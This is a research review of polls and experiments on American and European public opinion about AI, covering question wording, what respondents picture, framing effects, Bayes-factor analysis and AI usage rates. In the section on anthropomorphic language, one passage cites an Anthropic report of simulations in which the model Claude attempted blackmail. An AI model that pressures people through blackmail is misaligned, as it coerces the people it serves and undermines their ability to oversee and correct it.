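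At least one recent poll contradicts all five of Roser's surveys. Barrab (2026), in *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*, reports that HarrisX surveyed 2,011 registered voters in July 2026 and found 56% favourable towards AI and 36% unfavourable. In March, NBC had also asked voters for their overall view and found 26% favourable and 46% negative. Far more of NBC's respondents took neither side, but that can't explain the whole gap. Even if all of them had been favourable, NBC's negative share would still have been 10 points higher than HarrisX's. A real improvement in opinion between March and July is unlikely to explain it either, because Annenberg's results barely changed over those months. The remaining explanations are the sample, the exact wording or the questions that came before. The HarrisX result is a reason not to apply Roser's conclusion to every poll, but it is weak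 evidence against five random samples because it is a single outlier.

### What if only the words change?

Split-ballot experiments avoid the problem of different samples. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested ten names for systems that make decisions or help people make them, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" and "robot". Most participants were British.

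In the first experiment, 397 people each rated one name without any explanation of what the system did. They rated "artificial intelligence" as less familiar, less controllable and more human-like than "computer program". The name accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, but only 11% in how complex it seemed.

The system's name had no significant effect on another set of ratings, which compared its ability with a human's on 13 tasks. On a five-point scale, the ratings for the ten names were within 0.2 points of each other. Ratings varied much more by task, with a range of 1.8 points from diagnosing mental illness, the lowest, to predicting the weather, the highest.

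The second experiment gave 622 people a short scenario in which a system either assigned maintenance jobs in a factory or evaluated customer-service staff from recordings of their calls. Overall, people trusted the system more and judged its decisions fairer when it was called an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence". But the effect depended on the task, and "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of any term for evaluating staff and the worst for assigning maintenance jobs.

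Langer and colleagues also used seven questions to measure whether people thought the procedure was just, and the name made no difference on this measure. They suggest that wording effects may average out over several questions, whereas fairness and trust had only one question each. Most poll results in the news also rest on a single question, so any wording effects can't average out.

The choice of name can affect whether a study appears to confirm earlier research. In the factory scenario, participants trusted "artificial intelligence" and an "algorithm" significantly less than a human manager, but the difference wasn't significant for "computer program" or "robot". An earlier study had found no significant difference, so a new study would have appeared to confirm that result if it had used only "robot", but to contradict it if it had used only "algorithm". Only about 45 people read each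 version of the scenario, though, so chance may partly explain which differences were significant.

Terms can also affect how anxious people feel. *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 conference paper by Ragot, Martin and Michaud-Redon, describes a preliminary study with 705 participants that produced a set of words related to AI. The researchers then tested how such terms affected the anxiety of 552 people, who viewed "computers" more favourably than "robots" or "new technologies". These terms aren't synonyms, so part of the effect may come from people thinking of different machines.

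Zhang and Dafoe found no statistically significant difference when they varied the terms in their survey of 2,000 Americans. They randomly assigned each respondent a statement that AI, robots, or "AI and robots" require careful management, according to GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*. Overall, 82% agreed and 6% disagreed. With about 670 people per version, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to four points, but not a large one.

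That statement was also very easy to agree with. In the European Union, 88% agreed with a nearly identical one in 2017, and *Preliminary survey results* (Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, 2023) again found broad consensus in the United States and Europe. When so few people disagree with a statement in any form, using a different name for the technology can't change the result much.

### How robust are answers about policy?

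Opinion was more divided on whether to pause AI development, but the wording still made little difference. On April 3, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", but it didn't mention any opponents. Support was 69%, and critics argued that the one-sided background had increased it.

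YouGov then tested that criticism by dividing a second sample into three random groups. Support was 58% among people who read no background, 61% among those who read the original version and 60% among those who read about both supporters and opponents. The one-sided background therefore added about three points at most. Less than two weeks earlier, support under the original version had been 69%, so the two polls differed by eight points on the same wording, more than twice the effect of the background. The experiment tested only about a sentence of background, and longer articles might have a different effect.

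Wording seems to matter more when people have little other information. Participants in Langer's first experiment knew only the system's name, which strongly affected their impressions. Every version of YouGov's question told respondents what the proposal was, so they could judge it without knowing who supported it. Changing the answer options, however, can affect the responses of even people with settled views, because they have to fit those views into the available choices.

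Answer options can make a large difference in questions about extreme risks. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, 73% in total. A few weeks later, in an Ipsos poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. Quinnipiac's total is more than twice the Ipsos figure, but people can be "somewhat concerned" about something they consider unlikely. The 38% who were very concerned is a better comparison, and it is only five points above the Ipsos figure.

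## What do people picture when a survey asks about "AI"?

A survey question about "AI" usually leaves respondents to decide what the word means. One person may think of ChatGPT, another of a robot in a film, and another of a friend who lost a job. People who answer the same question may therefore be giving opinions about different things. Dreksler and colleagues point out that even experts disagree about what counts as AI, so pollsters have no agreed definition to use.

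### Effects on oneself or on society

In October 2025, Second Raven put the Ipsos statement about benefits and drawbacks to 500 US adults. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing when they answered. Most had thought mainly of generative AI tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Others had thought of virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had pictured a futuristic AI unlike anything they used.

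The bigger divide was between people who had considered AI's effects on society and those who hadn't. Most had considered only effects on individuals, such as saving time or finding information. Of these, 62% agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks and 10% disagreed. The other 36% had also considered effects on society, most often lost jobs, followed by privacy and surveillance. Of these, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

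The overall result is an average of the two groups, weighted by their size. If $s$ is the share of people who consider society, then

$$\text{agree} = 62(1-s) + 31s \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{disagree} = 10(1-s) + 39s$$

With $s = 0.36$, this gives 51% and 20%, which matches the study's overall 50% and 20% apart from rounding. The same formulas show what would happen if more people considered society and each group kept answering as it did:

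| Share who consider society | Agree | Disagree | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36% (as in the study) | 51% | 20% | 29% |
| 60% | 43% | 27% | 29% |
| 87% | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| 100% | 31% | 39% | 30% |

The lower rows hold only if thinking about society makes people answer less favourably. The study can't establish this because it didn't randomly assign what people thought about. The interviewer also asked about their thinking after they had answered, so people who already disliked AI may have mentioned job losses to justify their answer. If so, prompting a contented ChatGPT user to think about job losses might change their answer very little.

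Other polls give the causal reading some support. In the Ipsos poll of October 2026, the same people judged AI's effects on society more harshly than its effects on themselves, and Pew finds a similar gap in what people expect. These results don't show how much weight people would give the effects on society in an overall verdict.

The study was also small, with about 180 people in the group that considered society. Even in a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 12 points, well above the group's 8-point lead for disagreement. It would be safer to say that one group was strongly favourable and the other was divided than that they gave "nearly opposite answers", as Second Raven puts it. The gap between the groups is still much too large to be chance. Second Raven published these results in its own post recommending AI interviews, and it didn't explain how it sorted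 people into the two groups.

Second Raven tested only the Ipsos statement, so it has no evidence about what people picture when they answer Pew's question. It therefore can't support its claim that the divide is why Ipsos and Pew got such different results in 2025. The divide doesn't even explain the near tie Ipsos got with this statement, because about 30% take neither side in every row of the table, far more than in the Ipsos poll.

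Second Raven also suggests that experts and the public may be thinking about different things when 73% of experts, but only 23% of the public, expect AI to have a positive impact on jobs. This explanation is less convincing because the question specifies jobs, though the two groups may still picture different kinds of AI or different jobs.

### Which technologies count as AI?

In June 2018, well before ChatGPT, Zhang and Dafoe studied what people count as AI. Their survey, run by YouGov, showed 2,000 American adults a list of ten technologies that all use AI or machine learning. About a quarter of the respondents, chosen at random, were asked to tick those that use "artificial intelligence (AI)". The others were asked about "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" instead, and no respondents were given a definition of their term.

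Among those who saw "AI", most ticked social robots (64%), virtual assistants such as Siri (63%), driverless cars (56%), smart speakers (55%) and drones that fly without a human controller (54%). Only 36% ticked Facebook's photo tagging and 28% ticked recommendations from Netflix or Amazon. Google Search and Google Translate also fell short of a majority. The five technologies that most people ticked all talk or move by themselves, while photo tagging, recommendations, search and translation work inside a website or app.

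The Center for the Governance of AI reports in its statistical appendix that the choice of term affected how many people ticked each of the ten technologies except social robots. But it had no clear effect on answers to the same survey's question about careful management, so a different word can apparently change what people picture without changing their opinion.

The first of Zhang and Dafoe's three explanations for the unticked boxes is carelessness. Among people who saw "robotics", only 62% ticked social robots, even though the name contains the word "robots". Their regression implies that someone who finished the survey in 5 minutes ticked about two fewer technologies than someone who took the median time of 13 minutes. Taking longer than the median made almost no difference. But careless people would presumably skip boxes of all kinds, so carelessness doesn't explain why so many more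 people ticked Siri than Netflix recommendations.

The second explanation is that many people knew little about AI. In a 2017 survey, nearly half of Americans said they were unfamiliar with it. The third is the "AI effect", the tendency to stop counting a technology as AI once it becomes commonplace. That fits Google Search well, but virtual assistants were also in wide use by 2018, so the effect can't be the full explanation.

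Later surveys also found gaps in people's awareness of where AI is used. Dreksler and colleagues cite an international survey from 2022 in which 25% of respondents didn't know that virtual assistants use AI, 50% didn't know that email filters do, and 64% didn't know that apps for renting out homes do. In Britain in 2023, 17% of adults said they could often or always recognise when they were using AI, while 33% said they could hardly ever or never recognise it. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* found that many Americans were aware of common uses of AI, but fewer could identify all six examples in the survey.

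In late 2024, Gallup (2025) and the Telescope Foundation surveyed 3,975 US adults from a random panel. The survey asked whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, and separately whether they had used six common kinds of product that contain AI. While 99% had used at least one of the six, only 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product. So at least 63% of adults had used AI, by Gallup's definition, but did not say they had. Tech Brew (2025) accidentally reversed the 36% figure, reporting that 64% had said they used such products.

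Semafor reports that the products in Gallup's survey included Siri, Google Maps, Instagram, Netflix and eBay. Most people recognised the AI in personal assistants, but fewer did so for maps, weather apps and streaming. Gallup concludes that almost two-thirds of Americans are unaware of using AI. Some surely are, but others may know that Netflix uses an algorithm to recommend films and still not think of watching one as using AI. The survey defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", and people can reasonably disagree about whether a weather app fits that definition.

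Even so, 67% of Americans said they had a good understanding of AI in a 2023 Ipsos survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite. They may well have understood the kind of AI they were picturing.

A survey can tell people what to picture. Before asking about support for AI, Zhang and Dafoe gave respondents a definition and five uses, drawn at random from a list of 14 that included translation and disease diagnosis. 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. They then asked the same people about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. Support fell to 31% and opposition rose to 27%. A definition makes it clearer what people are judging, but the result depends on the examples. A poll that mentions disease diagnosis may get more favorable answers than one that gives no examples.

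### Robots, progress and Pandora's box

Some surveys let people say what they picture in their own words. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022), NORC asked a random panel of 1,936 US adults in March 2020 for "the first thing that comes to mind" when they think about AI. Robots were by far the most common answer, at 29%, and 13% mentioned computers. In a British survey from around the same time, a quarter of respondents thought AI simply meant robots. By October 2025, most of Second Raven's respondents had chatbots in mind. Second Raven asked about "products and services", which may have steered people away from robots, but ChatGPT has probably also changed what people picture.

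Some answers contained a judgement as well as an image. Brewer and colleagues looked for two ideas that are common in news about technology. The first, "social progress", is that a technology can solve problems and improve life. About 9% of people volunteered this idea, often saying just that AI is helpful. The second, "Pandora's box", is that a technology creates dangers nobody can control. It appeared in 13% of answers, which mentioned surveillance, lost jobs or machines taking over. Only 56 people, about 3%, wrote about a takeover or the end of the world.

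These ideas were associated with people's attitudes to AI. Brewer and colleagues measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, and people who had mentioned social progress scored 0.39 points higher than otherwise similar people, while those who had mentioned Pandora's box scored 0.26 points lower. As in Second Raven's study, it isn't clear whether the ideas or the attitudes came first, and the researchers say they can't tell whether people used the ideas as reasons or as rationalisations. Many answers were only a word or two long, so more people may have held both ideas than wrote them down.

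### Do people get these ideas from films and the news?

The 2020 survey gives little sign that science fiction explains people's fears of AI. In that survey, 11% of respondents mentioned science fiction, and many of them named threatening machines such as the Terminator or HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Those who mentioned science fiction were no more opposed to AI than otherwise similar people. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely to mention it, but no more likely to describe AI as a Pandora's box.

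People's ideas were more clearly linked to whether they followed technology news. Those who did were more likely to mention both social progress and Pandora's box. The balance of public responses differed from that of the coverage, though. Among 114 AI stories from major American news organisations that year, 55% featured social progress and 33% featured Pandora's box, while the public mentioned Pandora's box more often.

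NORC interviewed 1,205 of the same people again about six months later, so Brewer and colleagues could track changes in attitude. People who followed technology news almost every day had become about 0.3 points more favourable on the five-point scale than those who rarely followed it. Watching science fiction made no difference on average, but its effect seemed to depend on other habits. Among regular followers of technology news, science fiction fans ended up more supportive than people who didn't watch it (2.89 against 2.30). Among science fiction fans, those who often talked about technology were much less supportive than those who never did (1.77 against 2.65).

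The researchers suggest that positive news made friendly fictional machines seem more plausible, while conversations were more often about the menacing ones. This is speculative because they didn't record what people watched or discussed. The combinations together explained less than an additional 1% of the variation in attitudes. The effect of the news may also have changed since 2020, because it presumably depends on how favourable the coverage is.

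A later survey suggests that stories about AI can give people both hopes and fears. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2022 survey of 1,035 Americans from opt-in panels about AI image generators. People who watched more science fiction or followed technology news more closely were more supportive of AI art, but also more likely to believe that image generators take artists' jobs and steal their styles. These people may have had more thoughts about the subject, both good and bad. A single question about whether they were for or against AI art would have missed this mix of views.

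### Hopes, fears and metaphors

Some ideas about AI are much older than the technology. Researchers study shared visions of the future, which they call "sociotechnical imaginaries", in novels, films, news and political speeches. Dreksler and colleagues describe a 2019 analysis of fiction and non-fiction about AI, in which Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal found four main hopes (immortality, ease, gratification and dominance) and four main fears (dehumanisation, obsolescence, uprising and displacement).

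Cave and other researchers also presented common stories about AI to more than a thousand people in the UK. Half of the stories were optimistic and half were pessimistic, but most of them made people more concerned than excited, so at least one optimistic story must have had this effect. This could help explain why promises about AI don't always reassure the public. Someone who hears that machines will do all the work, for example, may think of an easy life or of having no job.

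How seriously people take fiction may matter more than how much of it they watch. In another study that Dreksler and colleagues cite, people who thought entertainment media portray AI realistically were more likely to see it as a potential companion or an apocalyptic robot. Those who didn't were more likely to think of automated jobs or surveillance. But people who already expected killer robots may have found such films realistic for that reason.

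Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) published the largest collection of open-ended answers in *From tools to thieves*. In each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked about 1,000 Americans on Prolific to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". They blocked copying and pasting and removed answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's, which left 11,790 metaphors. Most fell into 20 groups, including tools, brains, gods and thieves.

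The researchers used a language model to measure how human the AI in each metaphor was. For the metaphor "AI is a teacher", they compared the model's probability for "He is a teacher" or "She is a teacher" with its probability for "It is a teacher". By this measure, the metaphors became 34% more human-like over the period. A similar measure of warmth, meaning how friendly and caring the AI seemed, rose by 41%.

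Pew's figures for concern barely moved in that time, so people apparently came to see AI as friendlier without worrying about it less. The two results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues asked for a metaphor for how AI works, and a person can compare it to a helpful friend while expecting it to eliminate jobs. Their participants were also volunteers on an opt-in platform, although they closely matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity and education.

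The metaphors people chose for AI, together with the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness, explained 21% of the variation in their trust in AI and 18% of the variation in their willingness to use it. People who chose "thief", one of the metaphors most closely tied to these attitudes, trusted AI less and were less willing to use it. Most of the variation remains unexplained, so a person's metaphor doesn't reliably predict whether they would use AI.

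People can most easily picture what they have seen for themselves. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans on Prolific scenarios in which a fictional chatbot goes wrong. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of problems that arise earlier, such as developers collecting data in questionable ways. A poll about the risks of generative AI may therefore mostly measure concern about the risks that users can see.

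### Can non-users think of a use for AI?

Some people may not use chatbots because they can't think of anything to do with them. This is plausible, but none of these studies asked non-users about it. One difficulty is identifying non-users, since Gallup's survey found that many people who say they don't use AI use it every week. A useful question would have to name chatbots or another specific kind of tool.

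Individual accounts suggest other reasons. MarketBeat interviewed a woman who stopped writing emails with ChatGPT after learning about its environmental impact and possible harm to her writing and thinking skills. She still occasionally uses AI for ideas at work. She could easily think of a use for ChatGPT but decided against it. We can't tell from one account how common that is, and someone who has given up one use differs from someone who has never tried the tools.

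It would be better to start with an open question, because a list of possible uses might give non-users ideas they had lacked. Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* does this for attitudes, letting people explain in their own words why they are more concerned or more excited. If a pollster asked non-users in the same way why they don't use AI, and only then showed them some uses, it could separate people who had never thought of a use from those who had and didn't want it.

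## Can the way AI is described change people's opinion of it?

Reading a text about AI can change people's opinion of it, at least for a few minutes. The evidence comes from experiments on framing effects, in which randomly chosen groups read different texts before answering the same questions. People who read about AI's dangers give more negative answers than people who read about its benefits, sometimes by a large margin. The content of a text seems to matter much more than its style, and describing AI in human-like terms makes little difference to general opinions.

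### One sentence and a few pictures

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested whether describing AI in terms of social progress or as a Pandora's box affects support for it. They used the March 2020 NORC survey of 1,936 American adults that also asked what first came to mind about AI. One group read that, according to some people, AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". Another read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both statements and a fourth read neither. Everyone then answered three questions about developing, funding and banning AI, and the researchers averaged the answers into a scale of support from 0 to 4.

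Average support was 2.59 after the progress sentence, 2.55 after both sentences, 2.50 after neither and 2.41 after the Pandora's box sentence. Only the small difference between the progress and Pandora's box groups was statistically significant, so neither sentence had a detectable effect compared with no sentence.

The group that read neither sentence still read a definition that mentioned "computers being able to think for themselves". A definition can also affect people's ideas. In a pilot for FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 250 people read one-sentence definitions that described AI as a way of finding patterns in data. Their answers to factual questions about AI improved, although only 21% said their understanding had changed.

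Bingaman and colleagues also showed most people pictures of the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, friendly robots, or menacing film robots such as the Terminator. The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but their effect depended on the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the virtual assistants with the progress sentence, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the menacing robots with the Pandora's box sentence. That gap exaggerates the effect, because it compares the two most extreme of 16 groups. With about 120 people per group, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by about 0.3 points even if the messages had no effect.

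### Longer texts and more specific questions

Longer texts had larger effects in a May 2024 experiment with 3,165 Americans from an opt-in panel, published in Science Communication in 2025. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for health care, jobs, public safety and education. A second group read a similar article about the risks in the same areas, and a control group read only a short definition. Participants then rated the impact AI would have on those four areas and on people's quality of life, using a seven-point scale. Compared with the control group, the positive article raised the average rating by 0.40 points and the negative one lowered it by 0.80.

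Support for developing AI rose by 0.24 points after the positive article and fell by 0.67 after the negative one. The published text gives the same two figures for a different question, whether the benefits outweigh the risks, so one pair may be a mistake.

Another problem is that the survey ended early for people who spent less than 30 seconds on their article. The final control group had 1,330 people, while the two reading groups had 829 and 877. If the groups started equal, about a third of the readers dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more interested in AI. This matters less for the comparison between the two articles, because both groups lost readers.

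Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans on Prolific a positive paragraph about AI and the environment, a negative one, or no text. The positive paragraph said AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more if combined with other policies. The negative one said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. Each paragraph cited either a scientist or the news, but the source made almost no difference.

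People rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Those who read nothing averaged 8.5. Reading the positive paragraph raised the average by 20.5 points, and reading the negative one lowered it by 29.4. When the researchers asked readers what the text said about AI's impact, their answers averaged above 70 for the positive versions and below −70 for the negative ones. Readers' own views moved only about a third of the way towards those figures, so they weren't simply repeating what they had read.

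The negative paragraph also affected opinions on subjects it hadn't mentioned. It lowered ratings of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points and reduced people's plans to use chatbots, while the positive paragraph had no clear effect on either. Brodeur and colleagues point out that this difference may come from the details of the texts, since the negative paragraph was about AI in general and named ChatGPT, while the positive one was about buildings. The two mock news articles are a fairer test of whether bad news about AI affects opinion more than good news, because they covered the same topics. The negative article had about twice the effect of the positive one.

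### Does one fear crowd out another?

Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants from Prolific, mostly Americans and some from Britain. Participants saw either five short news items about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, or no news items.

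The items about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. There was no such effect in the third and largest experiment. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

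For individual readers, then, the new worry mostly added to the old ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, notes that this does not settle whether such warnings affect what governments and funders focus on.

Some alarming messages have little effect. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but did not meaningfully change their views on when job losses would come or on whether the government should pay for retraining or a basic income. Perhaps a date alone gives people little new reason to worry.

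### Trust in an AI that explains science

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments conducted in Germany in August 2025 with people from an opt-in panel. Participants answered questions about AI as a source of scientific information, a narrower subject than AI in general.

In the first experiment, 862 people read an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. Each version of the article stressed either progress or risks, and described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither. When the article used neither description, people who read the progress version trusted AI 0.43 points more on a seven-point scale than those who read the risk version.

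This main framing result seems to hold only for the plain article. The researchers' estimates imply that the gap was 0.03 points when the article described the chatbot as human-like and −0.05 points when it called the chatbot machine-like. Either description may have reassured people who read about the risks, which would explain why the progress version had no advantage. Averaged over all three descriptions, the framing effect was only about 0.14 points.

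In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages that again stressed either progress or risks, and then talked to a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. The article had no significant direct effect on their trust in the chatbot (an estimated difference of 0.11 points), though by then they could also judge the chatbot by their conversation with it. The progress version made people less afraid, and less fearful people trusted the chatbot more, but this indirect effect was only about 0.05 points.

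Participants' inattention may have weakened the effects in both experiments. Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions, but they relaxed the rule because it would have removed about three-quarters of the sample.

### Does it matter if AI "thinks"?

Critics often object to saying that AI "thinks", "understands" or "decides", because such language may make people overestimate it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether this language changes people's opinions of AI. They used Prolific to recruit Americans without a computer science background and analysed responses from 815 of them.

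Each person read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles. Some read about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and others about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. The researchers edited the excerpts into two versions with the same content, one using human-like descriptions of AI and the other neutral ones. For example, the human-like version describes how nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the neutral version has "the mechanisms behind them". The neutral texts also tended to present AI as a tool that people use rather than something that acts by itself.

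A fifth group of 97 people read warnings of catastrophe instead. These came from a Center for AI Safety paper, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which its model Claude attempted blackmail.

Everyone answered questions before and after reading. The table shows the average change in each group for three of the 13 outcomes, all on five-point scales. A plus sign in the first column means people came to see AI's effect on society as more positive.

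| What people read | AI's effect on society | Faith in safety testing | Fear of losing control of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language models, human-like | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, neutral | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, neutral | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Warnings of catastrophe | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

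Human-like language barely changed people's opinions of AI's effect on society. Even before reading, the people given the human-like text about language models rated that effect 0.36 points higher than those given the neutral text, either by chance or because of who passed the reading test. A survey that asked only afterwards would have shown the same gap, and researchers could have mistaken it for a large effect of the language.

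The warnings did change some opinions. Hou and colleagues compared this group only with itself, before and after reading, and found strong evidence of a change in views of AI's effect on society and in faith in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive for fear of losing control.

That last result may understate the effect of the warnings. The questions about control were different the second time and more extreme. One, for instance, was whether humans might be unable to turn AI off. This probably explains why agreement fell in every group. It fell by 0.14 points after the warnings but by an average of about 0.54 after the other texts, which suggests that the warnings increased fear of losing control of AI as well. The size of that increase is hard to estimate because agreement fell about twice as much after the texts on recommendation systems as after those on language models.

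Participants also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot in their own words. Hou and colleagues report strong evidence that people used more human-like language after reading the warnings, but the Bayes factor they give, 2.671, is inconclusive by their own thresholds.

### How can data support "no effect"?

An ordinary significance test can't show that human-like language has no effect. If the difference between two groups isn't significant, there may be no effect, or there may be too few people to detect one. A Bayes factor can distinguish between these cases. It compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

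$$BF_{01} = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid \text{no effect})}{p(\text{data} \mid \text{some effect})}$$

A value of 5 means the data are five times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one. Hou and colleagues treat values above 3 as moderate evidence for no effect and values above 10 as strong evidence. Values between 1/3 and 3 are inconclusive, and values below 1/3 favour an effect.

To calculate this, the researchers have to say what "some effect" means. They assumed that effects would be spread around zero with a standard deviation $\tau$ equal to one-eighth of the scale, or 0.5 points on a five-point scale. If two groups change by exactly the same amount, the Bayes factor is then

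$$BF_{01} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\tau^2}{s^2}}$$

where $s$ is the standard error, the typical size of a difference caused by chance. The texts about language models are a good example, because opinions about society rose by 0.13 points in both groups. The published Bayes factor of 6.64 implies a standard error of about 0.0762:

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{0.5^2}{0.0762^2}} = 6.64$$

With a tenth as many readers, the standard error would be about 0.24 and the Bayes factor only 2.3, which is inconclusive. The p-value would be close to 1 for both experiments, so it couldn't show that the larger one provides stronger evidence of no effect.

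When Hou and colleagues combined the texts about both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with Bayes factors between 3.8 and 9.2. The evidence was inconclusive for the remaining outcome, people's views on whether AI will be as good as human teachers.

These results depend on the size of effect the researchers were looking for. They repeated the analysis for each technology with $\tau$ half as large, so that "some effect" meant a smaller one. Only two of the 13 outcomes for language models and three of the 13 for recommendation systems still gave moderate evidence of no effect. The rest were inconclusive. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect but can't rule out a small one. For language models and society, the standard error gives a margin of about 0.15 points either way, or 4% of the scale's length.

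### Which messages change opinions most?

The experiments used different scales, but dividing each difference between groups by the length of the scale makes the results roughly comparable. A difference of 100% would mean that everyone in one group gave the lowest answer and everyone in the other gave the highest.

| Texts compared | What people judged | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive and negative sentence (Bingaman and colleagues) | Support for AI | 4.5% |
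| Positive and negative mock news article | AI's impact on jobs, health care and other areas | 20% |
| Positive and negative paragraph (Brodeur and colleagues) | AI's effect on the environment | 25% |
| The same paragraphs | AI's effect on humanity | 6% |
| Progress and risk article, all versions (Silva Luna and colleagues) | Trust in AI as a source on science | 2% |
| Human-like and neutral texts (Hou and colleagues) | AI's effect on society | Under 1% |
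| Warnings and the other four texts (Hou and colleagues) | AI's effect on society | 13% |

How closely the question matches the text explains the pattern better than length alone. Brodeur and colleagues' single paragraph had the largest effect, while several pages of human-like language had almost none. The same paragraphs moved opinions about the environment four times as much as opinions about humanity. People may have known little about AI's energy use beforehand, but they could draw on many other things when judging its effect on humanity. The general questions in national polls are more like the question about humanity, so a single article probably wouldn't change the answers much.

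Most rows compare positive texts with negative ones, which makes the effects look larger than they would if each text were compared with no text.

### Would the effects last?

These experiments measured opinions soon after people had read the texts, so they can't show how long the effects last. Research on other subjects suggests that most of the change may fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI shifted people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points, but only 1.9 points remained when the researchers contacted the participants again. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4. If the 25% difference in opinions about the environment shrank by the same proportion as the AI's effect, it would fall to less than 4%.

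Outside experiments, however, people see messages about AI again and again. Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could build up with repeated exposure, which a single session can't measure.

People also hear opposing messages, but only Bingaman and colleagues tested how that affects support. Support among people who read both sentences fell between that of the two groups who read only one, as it would if the messages partly cancelled out, but it wasn't significantly different from either. Reading two sentences side by side is also very different from hearing a public argument, in which one side may be louder or more trusted.

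Finally, participants had little choice about what to read. The FrameWorks Institute kept each message on the screen for at least 30 seconds, and Hou and colleagues paid people $16.50 and excluded those who failed a reading test. Many participants would never have opened the article outside an experiment.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion at Harvard. Estimates rose less among people who already knew more about the subject. The study had no comparison group, and people who choose to attend an event about existential risk, with a median estimate of 50% beforehand, are hardly typical of the public.

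## How many people use AI tools, and how reliable are their reports?

In surveys taken between March and May 2026, either 50% or 65% of American adults said they had used an AI tool in the past week. Ipsos, polling for Epoch AI, found 50%. *AI Usage in America* (2026), SSRS's summary of polling by Edison Research, reports 65%, as does an Elon University poll described in Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026). When Pew Research Center asked in February whether people ever use chatbots, 49% said they did. The table also includes the NORC survey behind Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?*, although it dates from 2025.

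| Survey | Dates and sample | What it measured | Users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23, 2026; 5,119 adults | Ever using chatbots "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot" | 49% |
| Ipsos for Epoch AI | March 3–6, 2026; 2,021 adults | "Which of the following AI services have you used in the past week?" | 50% |
| SSRS (Edison Research) | May 14–18, 2026; about 1,000 adults | Use of an AI platform in the past week | 65% |
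| Rainie and Anderson (Elon University) | May 14–18, 2026; 1,505 adults | Use of a large language model in the past week | 65% |
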